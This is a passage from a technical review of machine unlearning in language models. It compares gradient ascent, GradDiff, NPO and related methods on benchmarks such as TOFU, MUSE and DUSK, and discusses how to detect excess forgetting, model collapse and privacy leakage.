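The sample replies from the Phi-1.5 run are consistent with these numbers. At step 20, the model gave the wrong title for Kalkidan Abera's latest book, *The Hidden Truth of the Leaky Gut*, but still correctly said that Aysha Al-Hashim, a retained author, had occasionally written historical fiction. By step 250, it answered the first question by repeating "Kuwait" and broke off its answer to the second at "While Aysha Al-s".

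Wang and colleagues present the step-20 replies as examples of proper unlearning, but the reply about Abera is not typical of the forget set at that stage. At step 25, the model still had 81 per cent of its original recall of the forget set, so it had lost few of the other answers. The model had not both forgotten thoroughly and kept its held-out knowledge at any measured step, although the measurements were 25 steps apart and could have missed a brief period when it had.

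By the end of training, plain ascent and the KL variant scored 0.000 on both held-out and forget data, for both models and all three splits. GradDiff also reached 0.000 on every forget set, but its retain term usually preserved some held-out recall, at best about a third of the original. On Phi-1.5, it kept 0.106, 0.158 and 0.164 out of 0.668 on the 1, 5 and 10 per cent splits. On Llama-2-7B, it kept 0.301 and 0.318 out of 0.914 on the two smaller splits and nothing on the largest.

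### Why the retain loss recovered and held-out recall did not

In the Phi-1.5 run, the retain loss recovered after its brief jump, but held-out recall did not. Wang and colleagues point out that they computed the retain loss on examples that GradDiff was training on. GradDiff corrected the model on those examples directly, but its objective does not include the held-out examples, so the model can recover them only through what they share with the training examples, such as sentence patterns.

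The held-out scores fit this explanation. Phi-1.5's looser "similar" score rose from 0.068 at step 50 to 0.618 at step 250, two-thirds of its original 0.918, while word-for-word recall recovered to only a quarter of its original level. The model seems to have relearned the phrasing of TOFU's answers but much less of their content.

GradDiff also trained on only part of the retain set. It pairs each forget example with one retain example, so five passes through 400 forget examples use at most 2,000 of the 3,200 retain examples available for training.

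However, the comparison uses loss for one group of examples and exact recall for another. A wrong token near the end of an answer may hardly affect the average loss, yet it can bring exact recall close to zero. Some of the difference between the groups may therefore come from the change of measure, and finding out how much would require both measures for both groups.

### Confident nonsense

Wang and colleagues name two harms of excessive unlearning. Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of knowledge that the model should have kept. Extreme confabulation is incoherent output on forgotten questions, produced with very high confidence. They measure confidence as

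$$p\big(f(x)\mid x;\theta\big)^{1/|f(x)|}$$

where $f(x)$ is the model's own reply to the question $x$ and $|f(x)|$ is its length in tokens. This is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens it produced. If every token had a probability of 0.9, the confidence is 0.9, however long the reply.

In the Phi-1.5 run, the model's confidence on forgotten questions approached 1 in the later stages, while its confidence on retained questions dropped sharply. A filter that rejected low-confidence replies would therefore let through broken replies such as the repeated "Kuwait" and discard many replies about authors the model was supposed to remember.

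Gradient ascent should produce high confidence, since it raises the probability of the most likely wrong token more than that of any other. Huang and colleagues define collapse similarly, as a state in which a few tokens receive nearly all the probability whatever the input. Repetition probably inflates the figure as well, because a word that has just appeared twenty times in a row is easy to predict.

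### Is nonsense acceptable on forgotten questions?

Yao and colleagues accepted nonsensical output because they only wanted to keep certain text from appearing. Wang and colleagues partly agree. When the aim is to remove private, copyrighted or harmful text, they consider coherent output less important than removing the text and preserving other knowledge. They consider coherence more important when unlearning is the first step in correcting an outdated fact, since the later edit should be easier if the model's grammar and phrasing are intact.

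Wang and colleagues object to nonsense output mainly because it can reveal what the developer removed. An attacker could collect a wide range of texts from the internet and prompt the model with each. The texts that produce nonsense are probably the deleted ones. Wang and colleagues did not test this argument.

The attacker must already have the text, so the attack reveals only that the text was deleted. This can still be a serious privacy problem, because a person's deletion request may itself be sensitive. It matters much less for weapons knowledge, where a developer could openly say which topics it had removed.

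The risk is greatest when the rest of the model still works. After a full run of plain ascent, the model produces nonsense for every prompt, so an attacker learns nothing from it. Llama-2-7B is much more vulnerable to this attack after GradDiff on the 1 per cent split, because it scored 0.886 on held-out data but 0.021 on the forget set, using the looser score.

In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) measured a similar signal. They trained Llama-2-7B on 8,000 scientific abstracts and then unlearned the 400 in one subject category. They then used a membership inference test to distinguish the forgotten abstracts from text outside the training data. On the retrained model, the test had an AUC of 0.58, close to the 0.5 of random guessing.

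SCRUB, a method that alternates between forgetting and retaining updates, scored 0.03, meaning that in about 97 per cent of comparisons the forgotten abstract ranked as less familiar than text the model had never trained on. Such overshooting makes the deletion easy to detect. Neither form of gradient ascent exposed the deletion this way in this test. Plain ascent scored 0.65, not far from the retrained model, and GradDiff scored 0.82, closer to the original model's 0.91.

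The alternatives to nonsense also have drawbacks. Lu and colleagues note that a fixed refusal such as "I don't know" also makes it obvious whose data the developer removed. A fluent wrong answer hides the deletion better and is what a retrained model tends to give. When asked which book by the invented author Edward Patrick Sullivan best reflects his father's work as a radiologist, their retrained model made up the title *The X-Ray of Shadows*, while a collapsed model answered "keen keen keen".

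Wang and colleagues concede that such answers are hallucinations but consider them more acceptable than nonsense. This is reasonable for invented authors, but for real people a convincing falsehood could do more harm than visible nonsense because the reader can't recognize it. An honest refusal may then be better, despite what it discloses.

### Uncalibrated scores from the 2025 version

For the revised paper, Wang and colleagues repeated the tests with larger batches, a higher learning rate for Phi-1.5 and the answer-only form of extraction strength, so the figures are not comparable with those from 2024. They also added NPO and RMU. RMU pushes the model's internal activations on the forget set towards a random direction while holding those on retained text in place. Each cell lists the result for held-out data first and the forget set second.

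| Method | Phi-1.5, 1% | Phi-1.5, 5% | Phi-1.5, 10% | Llama-2-7B, 1% | Llama-2-7B, 5% | Llama-2-7B, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.44 / 0.60 | 0.44 / 0.56 | 0.44 / 0.53 | 0.83 / 0.80 | 0.83 / 0.77 | 0.83 / 0.83 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| KL variant | 0.05 / 0.01 | 0.09 / 0.00 | 0.11 / 0.00 | 0.17 / 0.00 | 0.20 / 0.00 | 0.27 / 0.03 |
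| NPO | 0.21 / 0.06 | 0.14 / 0.09 | 0.31 / 0.12 | 0.50 / 0.12 | 0.50 / 0.09 | 0.69 / 0.16 |
| RMU | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 |

Plain gradient ascent again ruined the model completely. RMU did the same without an ascent term, so other methods can also ruin a model under these settings. The KL variant did better than in 2024, when it scored zero throughout. One reason may be that the recommended weight on the KL term is 10 in the 2025 version, while the earlier experiments used 1.

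On the 5 per cent split, gradient ascent soon reduced Llama-2-7B's recall of the forget set to zero, but the forget loss kept climbing. Later steps could not reduce recall further, though they could still damage the rest of the model. Under NPO, the weight on the forgetting term fell almost to zero shortly after the first pass, and recall hardly changed after that. Wang and colleagues call this incomplete unlearning.

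The KL variant forgot more than NPO but retained less, so these scores don't show which is better. Wang and colleagues judged GradDiff and the KL variant promising after tuning the weight on the retain term and matching the methods on retained performance, a less critical assessment than in 2024.

### Newer models

Lu and colleagues compared unlearning methods on Llama-2-7B and the newer Qwen3-8B, using the 10 per cent TOFU split and the paper abstracts. They trained low-rank adapters and averaged the results of three runs. The table gives ROUGE-L overlap with the correct text, first for the forget set and then for the retain set. The goal is to match the retrained model's scores.

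| Method | TOFU, Llama-2-7B | TOFU, Qwen3-8B | Abstracts, Llama-2-7B | Abstracts, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.91 / 0.90 | 0.85 / 0.81 | 0.83 / 0.90 | 0.78 / 0.84 |
| Retrained model | 0.38 / 0.92 | 0.38 / 0.83 | 0.17 / 0.91 | 0.17 / 0.85 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.20 / 0.28 | 0.40 / 0.46 |
| GradDiff | 0.42 / 0.60 | 0.28 / 0.35 | 0.24 / 0.44 | 0.21 / 0.43 |
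| NPO | 0.29 / 0.32 | 0.64 / 0.64 | 0.52 / 0.64 | 0.31 / 0.39 |

On TOFU, plain gradient ascent made the newer model collapse as completely as the older one. After plain ascent, all of Llama-2-7B's replies to questions it was meant to forget were gibberish, compared with 24 per cent after NPO and none after GradDiff. GradDiff's readable output contrasts with the 2024 runs. The adapters and the choice of hyperparameters may explain the difference.

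GradDiff did much worse, however, when Lu and colleagues added 400 paraphrases of forget examples to the retain set, so that the same facts appeared in both sets. On Llama-2-7B, its score fell from 0.60 to 0.10 on the retain set and from 0.42 to 0.003 on the forget set. A retrained model scored 0.91 on the retain set and 0.56 on the forget set in this setting. Real training data often repeats a fact in different words, so this setting may be closer to an actual deletion request than standard TOFU is.

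A model that produces gibberish may still have the knowledge it was meant to forget. When Lu and colleagues fine-tuned the unlearned models on the forget set, the model damaged by gradient ascent quickly regained the answers. Part of that gain must come from relearning to write sentences at all, since the model's overlap score started at zero.

*GRACE* (2026), which compares ways of selecting examples for unlearning, also reports heavy damage from GradDiff. When a Llama model unlearned hazardous biology with GradDiff, its utility fell from 0.68 to 0.18 with one selection method and to 0.34 with another. Forget quality was 0.99 or higher in both cases, so that score alone would not have revealed the damage.

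### An experiment that collapse made uninformative

*Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. After unlearning, such a model may leave a fact out of its answers but still write it in its reasoning. Li, Fan and Zhuang asked whether the fact's presence in the reasoning shows that the weights still hold it.

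The model was trained on 60 invented authors, each with a distinctive phrase called a canary. NPO was then applied to the answers only. Each test gave the model the first six tokens of a canary and checked whether the whole phrase appeared in the reasoning and in the answer. After 1,600 steps, it appeared in 83 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 60 per cent of the answers.

Li and colleagues then replaced the model's reasoning with a short fixed sentence that did not contain the canary, leaving the weights unchanged. The rate at which the canary appeared in the answers fell from 60 to 37 per cent. When they repeated the experiment with another random seed, the same replacement raised the rate from 68 to 100 per cent. The model's answers therefore depended heavily on the text just before them, and the gap between reasoning and answers was not enough by itself to determine what the weights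 stored.

Li and colleagues wanted to study models that had stopped giving the canaries in their answers but still included them in their reasoning. Gradient ascent did not produce this result at any checkpoint. After 100 steps, the canaries still appeared in about 87 per cent of both the answers and the reasoning. By the next checkpoint, at 400 steps, they had disappeared from both on all 360 test questions, and they did not return. A checkpoint between 100 and 400 steps might have shown canaries in the reasoning but not in the answers.

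NPO kept the model usable enough for the experiment but reduced its accuracy on 60 unrelated general-knowledge questions from 72 to 47 per cent. When asked to name the largest mammal, the model answered with the name of one of the invented authors.

### Runs that did not collapse

Zhou and colleagues note that ascent often works on small forget sets when training lasts only a few passes. The 2024 record of plain ascent on the 1 per cent split shows how narrow the margin can be:

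| Step | Phi-1.5, held-out | Phi-1.5, forget set | Llama-2-7B, held-out | Llama-2-7B, forget set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.668 | 0.673 | 0.914 | 0.874 |
| 5 | 0.677 | 0.487 | 0.901 | 0.780 |
| 7 | 0.597 | 0.121 | 0.783 | 0.454 |
| 10 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.603 | 0.096 |
| 15 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.186 | 0.008 |
| 20 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

At step 7, Phi-1.5 had lost 82 per cent of its recall of the forget set but only 11 per cent of its recall of held-out text. By step 10, it had lost all recall of both. Llama-2-7B declined more slowly, but by the time it had lost most of its recall of the forget set, it had also lost a third of its recall of held-out text.

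Five passes through the forget set take 25 steps on the 1 per cent split and 250 on the 10 per cent split, which is part of the reason small forget sets look safer. The step size reached its full value after 5 steps on the small set and after 50 on the large one, so a fair comparison counts each earlier step as a fraction of a full one.

With steps counted this way, Phi-1.5 had a held-out score of 0.597 after about 5 full steps on the small set, 0.120 after about 6.5 on the large set and 0.000 after about 8 on the small set. Llama-2-7B scored 0.783, 0.705 and 0.603 at the same points. The damage to held-out knowledge therefore grew with the number of full steps, whatever the size of the forget set. The advantage of a small set was that each example came up more often, so the model forgot it after fewer steps.

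The damage from ascent can also be limited when it is used for only partial forgetting. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) compares methods on Qwen3-8B after each had lowered accuracy on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, to 39 or 40 per cent, well above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Plain ascent lowered accuracy on the MMLU exam benchmark from 67.4 to 56.8 per cent and raised perplexity on ordinary text from 8.42 to 14.85. GradDiff did less harm, with an MMLU accuracy of 60.2 per cent and a perplexity of 11.20.

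A run can count as a collapse on one test and not on another. In *Crossing the Margin Cliff*, GradDiff left MMLU accuracy within 0.02 of its original level on all three Llama-3 models, including the largest, whose utility on TOFU had collapsed. A multiple-choice test requires only that the model rank the right option first, so it can miss severe damage to written answers.

The outcome can also vary widely between runs of the same method. When Lu and colleagues applied plain ascent to Qwen3-8B on the paper abstracts, the average retained score over three runs was 0.46, with a standard deviation of 0.33.

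## Detecting excess forgetting with retrained models and nearby knowledge

In tests by Lu, Pan and colleagues, plain gradient ascent cut Llama-2-7B's overlap with the correct answers to TOFU's forgotten questions to 0.00, while the retrained model scored 0.38. Treating lower scores as better would therefore rank the ruined model above the retrained one. The forget score is informative only when compared with the retrained model's. A model that scores well above 0.38 has probably forgotten too little, and one that scores well below it has probably forgotten too much.

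The original model can be a misleading reference even on retained data, because retraining also changes some of those answers. Dolgova and Stich therefore count a loss as collateral forgetting only if retraining would have avoided it.

### Forget quality

Maini and colleagues turned the comparison with a retrained model into a statistical test. They compute the truth ratio of each forget question under both models. Let $F_u(t)$ be the share of questions with a truth ratio of at most $t$ under the unlearned model, and $F_r(t)$ the same share under the retrained one. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest gap between the two:

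$$D=\max_t\,|F_u(t)-F_r(t)|$$

Forget quality is the test's p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. A value near 1 means the test found no sign of a difference.

For $n$ questions, the p-value is roughly $2e^{-nD^2}$ unless the gap $D$ is very small, so it depends heavily on the size of the forget set. Garg and colleagues found a p-value of about $10^{-15}$ for GradDiff on the 10 per cent split, which has 400 questions. This corresponds to a gap of about 0.30. On the 1 per cent split, with 40 questions, the same gap would give a p-value of about 0.05, the usual threshold. Scores from different splits therefore aren't comparable, and a pass on the small split may only mean it had too few questions to detect a difference.

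A low p-value also doesn't show whether the model has forgotten too little or too much. In the gradient ascent run whose forget quality peaked at the sixth step, the model had presumably forgotten too little before the peak and too much after it, but the p-value can be the same in both cases.

The truth ratio can also miss excess forgetting. It stays the same if the correct and false answers become less likely by the same factor, so two answers with a probability of one in a thousand have the same ratio as two with a probability of one in $10^{30}$. A model can therefore have a high forget quality and still write gibberish, which is why evaluations also need a utility score.

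### Privacy leakage

MUSE, the benchmark on news articles and the Harry Potter books, includes a score whose sign gives the direction of the error. It starts from a membership inference test based on each text's least probable tokens. The tester compares forgotten texts with texts from outside the training data and summarizes the result as an AUC. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *DUSK*, write the privacy leakage score as

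$$\text{leakage}=\frac{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{unlearned}}-\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}$$

The signs work as described only if the AUC is the chance that a forgotten text looks *less* familiar than an unseen one. The earlier test on paper abstracts used the reverse, where high values meant that the forgotten text looked familiar.

Suppose a tester forms 100 pairs, each with one forgotten and one unseen text, and obtains these invented results:

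| Model | Pairs in which the forgotten text looks less familiar | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | −96% |
| Forgot too little | 20 | −60% |
| Retrained | 50 | 0 |
| Forgot too much | 90 | +80% |

A negative score means that the forgotten texts still look more like training data than they would with a retrained model, and a positive score means that they look less so. The retrained model's AUC need not be 0.5 in practice. Jeung and colleagues point out that forgotten documents may share content with retained ones, so they can look more like training data than unseen text does, even after perfect unlearning.

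*Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues, 2026) reports this score for Llama-2-7B on both parts of MUSE. In each cell of the table, the first number is overlap with the correct answers to questions about forgotten text, the second is the same measure for retained text, and the third is leakage in per cent.

| Model | Books | News |
|---|---|---|
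| Original | 47.1 / 69.6 / −57.3 | 63.7 / 55.2 / −99.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 / 0.0 / −19.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 / +52.0 |
| GradDiff | 36.3 / 68.7 / −24.0 | 57.0 / 49.6 / −99.8 |
| KL variant | 34.6 / 62.1 / −24.7 | 63.1 / 52.1 / −99.5 |
| NPO | 5.3 / 10.6 / −55.7 | 37.3 / 35.6 / −84.8 |
| KL variant, adapters only | 0.0 / 62.2 / −3.7 | 60.1 / 52.3 / −99.7 |

On the news articles, leakage correctly identifies plain gradient ascent as excessive and the two variants with retain terms as having forgotten almost nothing. On the books, plain ascent ruined the model just as completely, but its leakage is negative, which would normally indicate too little forgetting. One possible reason is that a ruined model no longer responds differently to forgotten and unseen text, which would bring its AUC close to 0.5. If the retrained model's AUC were 0.62, that alone would produce a leakage of −19 per cent. Leakage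 is also misleading for NPO on the books, because it hardly changed even though NPO destroyed most of the retained knowledge.

Leakage is therefore hard to interpret without a score for retained knowledge. On the books, the method in the last row, which trained only low-rank adapters at a much higher learning rate, removed the answers targeted for unlearning, kept most of the retained ones and brought leakage close to zero. The same method achieved almost nothing on the news articles.

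### When no retrained model exists

Both scores require a second model for every forget set, which takes one more round of fine-tuning on TOFU, MUSE and DUSK. Forget quality also requires a paraphrase and false answers for each question, while privacy leakage requires comparable unseen texts and access to token probabilities.

When the text to be forgotten comes from a model's original pretraining, retraining the model without it is usually too expensive. A person who has requested deletion can typically check the result only by sending prompts to the model and reading its replies.

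*WaterDrum* (Lu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) proposes watermarks as a substitute for a retrained model. Before training, each data owner uses a secret key to rewrite their text, keeping its meaning but adding a faint statistical pattern to the choice of words. A model trained on the text reproduces the pattern in its output. After unlearning, the owner prompts the model with their texts and checks the replies for the pattern. A model that never trained on the marked text should score about zero, so zero serves as a reference point that doesn't require a retrained model.

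To test the idea, they did retrain models. They first measured how often a retained text scored higher than a forgotten one on a model retrained without the forget set, where a good measure should approach 1. They repeated this after adding paraphrases or exact copies of the forgotten text to the retain set, with a different owner's watermark. The results for a watermarked version of TOFU were:

| Measure | No duplicates | Paraphrases | Exact copies |
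|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Truth ratio | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Watermark | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.93 |

The truth ratio did only moderately well even without duplicates, so a truth ratio means little on its own. This does not invalidate forget quality, which compares two models on the same questions.

A second test used 8,000 scientific abstracts from 20 subject categories, with each category representing one owner. Lu, Niu and colleagues added increasing fractions of the forget set back to the training data and checked whether each measure rose from zero in proportion to the fraction added. The watermark score fitted a straight line through zero with an $R^2$ of 0.96 to 0.99. The $R^2$ for ROUGE-L was at most 0.69, partly because ROUGE-L isn't zero for a model that has never trained on the text.

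*WaterDrum*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, is better suited to detecting incomplete forgetting than excess forgetting. A correctly unlearned model and a ruined one both score about zero on the forgotten owner's watermark, so excess forgetting shows up only in the watermarks of owners whose data should have stayed. By these watermark scores, the KL variant of gradient ascent removed the forgotten abstracts very well but preserved little influence from the retained ones.

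The watermark also tracks wording rather than facts, so a model might lose an owner's pattern and still answer questions about the content. The owner must mark the text before training, so the method doesn't work for models that have already trained on unmarked text.

### Facts that should survive beside facts that should not

Testers can also look for excess forgetting directly, by asking about knowledge close to the forget set. *To Forget or Not?* (Tian, Liang and colleagues, 2024) presents an early benchmark of this kind, KnowUnDo, which divides the facts about each person or book into those a model should forget and those it should keep. For example, a model should forget where J.K. Rowling lives but keep the title of her best-known work.

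The privacy part covers 60 entries on invented authors. It has 510 questions about private details, such as home and email addresses, and 549 about public details, such as genre and awards. The copyright part covers 30 real books. Based on their reading of US copyright law, Tian and colleagues included requests to revise or continue a book among the 477 items to unlearn, and reviews and recommendations among the 1,113 to retain.

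They tested gradient ascent alone, ascent with several retain terms, and training on random labels or on likely but incorrect answers. On the privacy questions, ascent alone made Llama-2-7B-Chat answer 96.6 per cent of the private questions wrongly, but the model got only 2.5 per cent of the public ones right. GradDiff, which adds a retain term to ascent, raised accuracy on the public questions to 66.0 per cent when the retain term used public facts about the same authors. With unrelated text, accuracy was only 2.4 per cent. The retain term therefore did little to preserve the public facts unless its examples were closely related to them.

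When Tian and colleagues put the ordinary instruction "You are a helpful assistant" before the questions, the better GradDiff model performed significantly worse and some of its answers became nonsense. Their method, MemFlex, updates only the parts of the model where the forget gradient is large and points away from the retain gradient. It scored 83.0 per cent on forgetting and 81.8 per cent on retention.

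The paper also averages the two success rates, which hides excess forgetting. The original model scores 0 on forgetting and 100 on retention, for an average of 50. Plain gradient ascent, which forgot nearly everything, averages 49.5.

KnowUnDo has no retrained model, and its private and public facts do not overlap. DUSK covers the harder case in which the same fact appears in both a forgotten and a retained document, for example when a newspaper article and an encyclopedia entry describe the same earthquake. Unlearning the article should remove its wording from the model but keep the earthquake's magnitude and location.

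Jeung and colleagues had GPT-4 invent 120 professors and described them in five documents written in different styles, such as an interview or a list. Sixty of the professors appear in all five documents, and each document has 12 more who appear only there. They trained Llama-3-8B on all five, then tested nine methods for unlearning the first document, including gradient ascent and NPO with and without retain terms. The scores below measure overlap with the correct answers, except for the last column, which averages six general benchmarks.

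| Model | Only in the forgotten document | Shared | Only in retained documents | General benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.8 | 98.6 | 88.7 | 40.3 |
| Retrained | 5.2 | 98.3 | 84.8 | 40.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.3 | 50.7 | 52.5 | 37.5 |
| GradDiff | 38.2 | 63.7 | 63.6 | 39.0 |
| KL variant | 24.9 | 56.2 | 57.4 | 38.6 |
| NPO | 43.0 | 73.4 | 69.6 | 39.5 |
| RMU | 55.1 | 74.0 | 64.0 | 39.1 |

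All of these methods failed to remove some of the knowledge they targeted and also removed knowledge they should have kept. After gradient ascent, the model scored 24.3 on the knowledge it was meant to forget, compared with 5.2 for the retrained model. It also lost almost half of the shared knowledge, while the retrained model kept nearly all of it. The general benchmarks showed little of this loss.

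Jeung and colleagues stopped each run at the first epoch in which the score for retained-only knowledge fell below 70. They checked only once per epoch, so the final scores range from 50.7 to 69.6. Part of the difference between methods therefore comes from how far each score had fallen below 70 by the time of the check, which makes the ranking of methods less reliable than the comparison with retraining.

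Privacy leakage indicated over-forgetting for most methods and under-forgetting for NPO. With most methods, the forgotten document looked stranger to the model than unseen text, even though the model could still answer many questions about it. Jeung and colleagues recommend pairing privacy leakage with retain deviation, which applies the same formula to retained text and takes the absolute value. Retain deviation rose in nearly every run, including NPO's, so NPO disturbed retained text before the model had forgotten enough.

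### Pictures near a forgotten class

Finding retained examples close to the forget set takes work, and the retained data may not be available at all. Ha, Park and Yoon (2025), in *Unlearning's Blind Spots*, another ICML 2026 paper, avoid the problem for image classifiers by making the nearby examples from the forgotten ones. They change each forgotten picture slightly, in a direction that pushes the original model towards a different class. They then compare the unlearned model's prediction $p_u$ with a target $\tilde p_o$ derived from the original model:

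$$\mathrm{OU@}\varepsilon=\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{Div}\big(\tilde p_o(x)\,\|\,p_u(x)\big)\big]$$

Here $\varepsilon$ limits the change to each picture, and Div measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The target is the original model's prediction with the forgotten class removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up to add to 1. If the original model gives an altered cat picture probabilities of 0.5 for cat, 0.4 for dog and 0.1 for fox, the target after removing cats is 0.8 for dog and 0.2 for fox.

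Ha and colleagues removed one of the ten classes in CIFAR-10 and checked their measure against accuracy on the 2 per cent of retained test images closest to the forgotten class.

| Model | All retained test pictures | Closest 2 per cent | OU@ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0 | 57.8 | – |
| Retrained | 94.7 | 81.1 | 0.238 |
| Gradient ascent | 81.4 | 37.8 | 0.327 |
| Boundary Shrink | 87.2 | 54.4 | 0.144 |
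| UNSC | 93.9 | 75.6 | 0.158 |
| Spotter | 94.0 | 77.2 | 0.023 |

Gradient ascent did worst on the closest pictures, as expected. But the retrained model, which did best on them, has a higher OU@ε than three of the unlearned models, because it learned its own boundaries between the remaining classes and OU@ε counts any difference from the original model as damage. Ha and colleagues accept this because they aim to preserve the original model's knowledge rather than imitate retraining. OU@ε is also slightly lower for Boundary Shrink, which relabels forgotten pictures with their nearest other class, than for UNSC, although Boundary Shrink scored 21 points lower on the closest pictures. Their own method, Spotter, trains on nearly the same quantity that OU@ε measures.

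Language models have no fixed class that a tester could remove. Removing the word "historical" from every prediction would damage sentences that have nothing to do with Carmen Montenegro. Text also can't be changed by tiny amounts as pixels can, although rewording questions or slightly changing the model's internal representations might serve a similar purpose. The separate score for the closest retained examples is easier to apply to language models. In this experiment, the retrained model gained 23 points on those examples because the class most easily confused with them was gone. An unlearned model that kept the original accuracy on them would therefore seem undamaged when compared with the original model, but would score far below the retrained one.

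### How far the damage reaches

Unlearning can also remove knowledge far from the forget set, where standard tests may miss the loss. *PreUnlearn* (Su, Shah and Le, 2026) cites a 2025 study of these "knowledge holes" by Ko and colleagues. The study found that a model could lose a substantial amount of other knowledge while its scores on MMLU and the truthfulness test TruthfulQA stayed high.

To map the losses, Su and colleagues grouped Wikipedia passages with similar content into ten topics. They drew ten forget sets of 50 passages from each topic and unlearned each set separately, which gave 100 unlearned models per method. The base models were Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the methods were gradient ascent, NPO and UNDIAL, which trains a model towards an adjusted version of its own predictions.

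Damage was measured as perplexity after unlearning divided by perplexity before. A ratio of 2 means the typical probability of a correct token has halved. For Llama after gradient ascent, the average ratio was 5.20 on the forget set, 3.80 on other passages about the same topic and 2.42 on passages about other topics. On a logarithmic scale, which the training loss also uses, the damage to other topics was more than half the damage to the forget set. A model retrained without 50 Wikipedia passages would hardly differ from the original on other topics, so nearly all of the damage there is excess forgetting.

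The averages ranked in the same order for every combination of model and method, but their sizes differed greatly. On the forget set, gradient ascent reached a ratio of 12.85 with Qwen, while NPO and UNDIAL stayed between 1.05 and 1.65. Some topics were also more vulnerable than others, though it is unclear by how much. Su and colleagues say that damage varied by a factor of 2.15 between forget sets, but they give the same figure for the difference between the forget set and distant topics, where it matches the reported averages (5.20 divided by 2.42).

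Higher perplexity doesn't necessarily mean that a model has lost facts, so they also wrote multiple-choice questions about the passages for the Llama models unlearned with ascent:

| Passages | Perplexity ratio | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 4.97 | 61.4 | 52.1 |
| Same topic | 3.49 | 57.9 | 54.3 |
| Other topics | 2.31 | 59.0 | 56.2 |

The order is the same, but the losses look much smaller. The model could still answer most of the questions about the forget set that it could answer before, and it lost barely more on the same topic than on other topics. As in earlier tests, multiple choice may understate the damage to written answers.

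### Predicting damage before unlearning

Su and colleagues then tried to predict the damage from the texts alone. For a forget set $f$ and an evaluation set $e$, they predict the ratio

$$\rho=\frac{\log(\mathrm{PPL}_e^{\text{after}}/\mathrm{PPL}_e^{\text{before}})}{\log(\mathrm{PPL}_f^{\text{after}}/\mathrm{PPL}_f^{\text{before}})}$$

where PPL is perplexity. A value of 0 means no collateral damage, and 1 means that the evaluation set suffered as much as the forget set. From the Llama averages above, $\rho$ is about 0.81 for the same topic and 0.54 for other topics.

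The predictors use 80 features, such as the length and variety of the texts and how closely the two sets resemble each other, and need no gradients, unlike the leverage scores of Zhao and colleagues. Su and colleagues fitted three kinds of statistical model on nine topics, leaving out one topic at a time for testing, then tested them on a tenth, held-out topic. The table gives the share of the variation in $\rho$ that the best of the three models explained.

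| Base model and method | Leaving out one topic at a time | Tenth topic |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, gradient ascent | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Llama, NPO | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| Llama, UNDIAL | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Qwen, gradient ascent | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Qwen, NPO | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Qwen, UNDIAL | 0.83 | 0.89 |

These figures are somewhat optimistic because the best predictor was chosen after the results were known. For Qwen after gradient ascent, the three predictors explained 0.75, 0.50 and 0.26 of the variation on the tenth topic, and the one that explained 0.75 had been the weakest on the other nine.

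The distance between the average representations of the two sets was the strongest single feature, and the damage spread less when that distance was larger. Forget sets with longer passages, or with many closely similar passages, did more harm. The effects of individual length features are harder to interpret, because variation in length increased the predicted damage when Su and colleagues counted characters and reduced it when they counted words. These two features probably overlap too much for the regression to separate them.

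Using only the distance and similarity between the two sets' averages gave rank correlations with the actual damage of 0.43 for ascent, 0.35 for NPO and 0.60 for UNDIAL on Llama. Using all 80 features gave 0.54, 0.56 and 0.59. But elsewhere the paper reports 0.86 to 0.90 for UNDIAL across both base models under the same test, and it doesn't explain the discrepancy. How well the method can rank risky forget sets is therefore uncertain, although all these correlations are clearly better than chance.

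A developer could use such a ranking to choose between candidate forget sets, or to add retained examples on the topics most at risk. The predictor must first be trained on unlearning results, which here came from 100 runs for each combination of model and method. That much computation could be worthwhile for a company that handles many deletion requests on one model. For a single request, running the unlearning and measuring the damage afterwards would take less compute.

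## Comparing unlearning methods at equal retained performance

In the 2025 tests on TOFU, the KL variant of gradient ascent forgot more than NPO but kept less held-out knowledge, so choosing between them means deciding how much retained knowledge to give up for a little extra forgetting. Wang and colleagues avoid that decision with a procedure they call "unlearning with control". They first weaken the unlearning in each model until its held-out performance is back near the original level, a step they call calibration. Then they compare only how much the models have forgotten.

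### Three ways to hold unlearning back

In 2024, Wang and colleagues tested three controls. Objective capping limits the forget loss on each example to a maximum $\delta$, which turns GradDiff into

$$\min_\theta\;-\frac{1}{|D_f|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_f}\min\{\ell(y\mid x;\theta),\,\delta\}+L(D_r;\theta)$$

Once the loss on an example passes $\delta$, that example has no further effect on the updates. Early stopping ends the run after a chosen number of steps. Model mixing leaves the run alone and averages its result with the original model:

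$$\theta_{\text{mix}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_o+\alpha\,\theta_u$$

Here $\theta_o$ are the original parameters and $\theta_u$ are the unlearned ones. Setting $\alpha=0$ gives the original model, and $\alpha=1$ gives the fully unlearned one.

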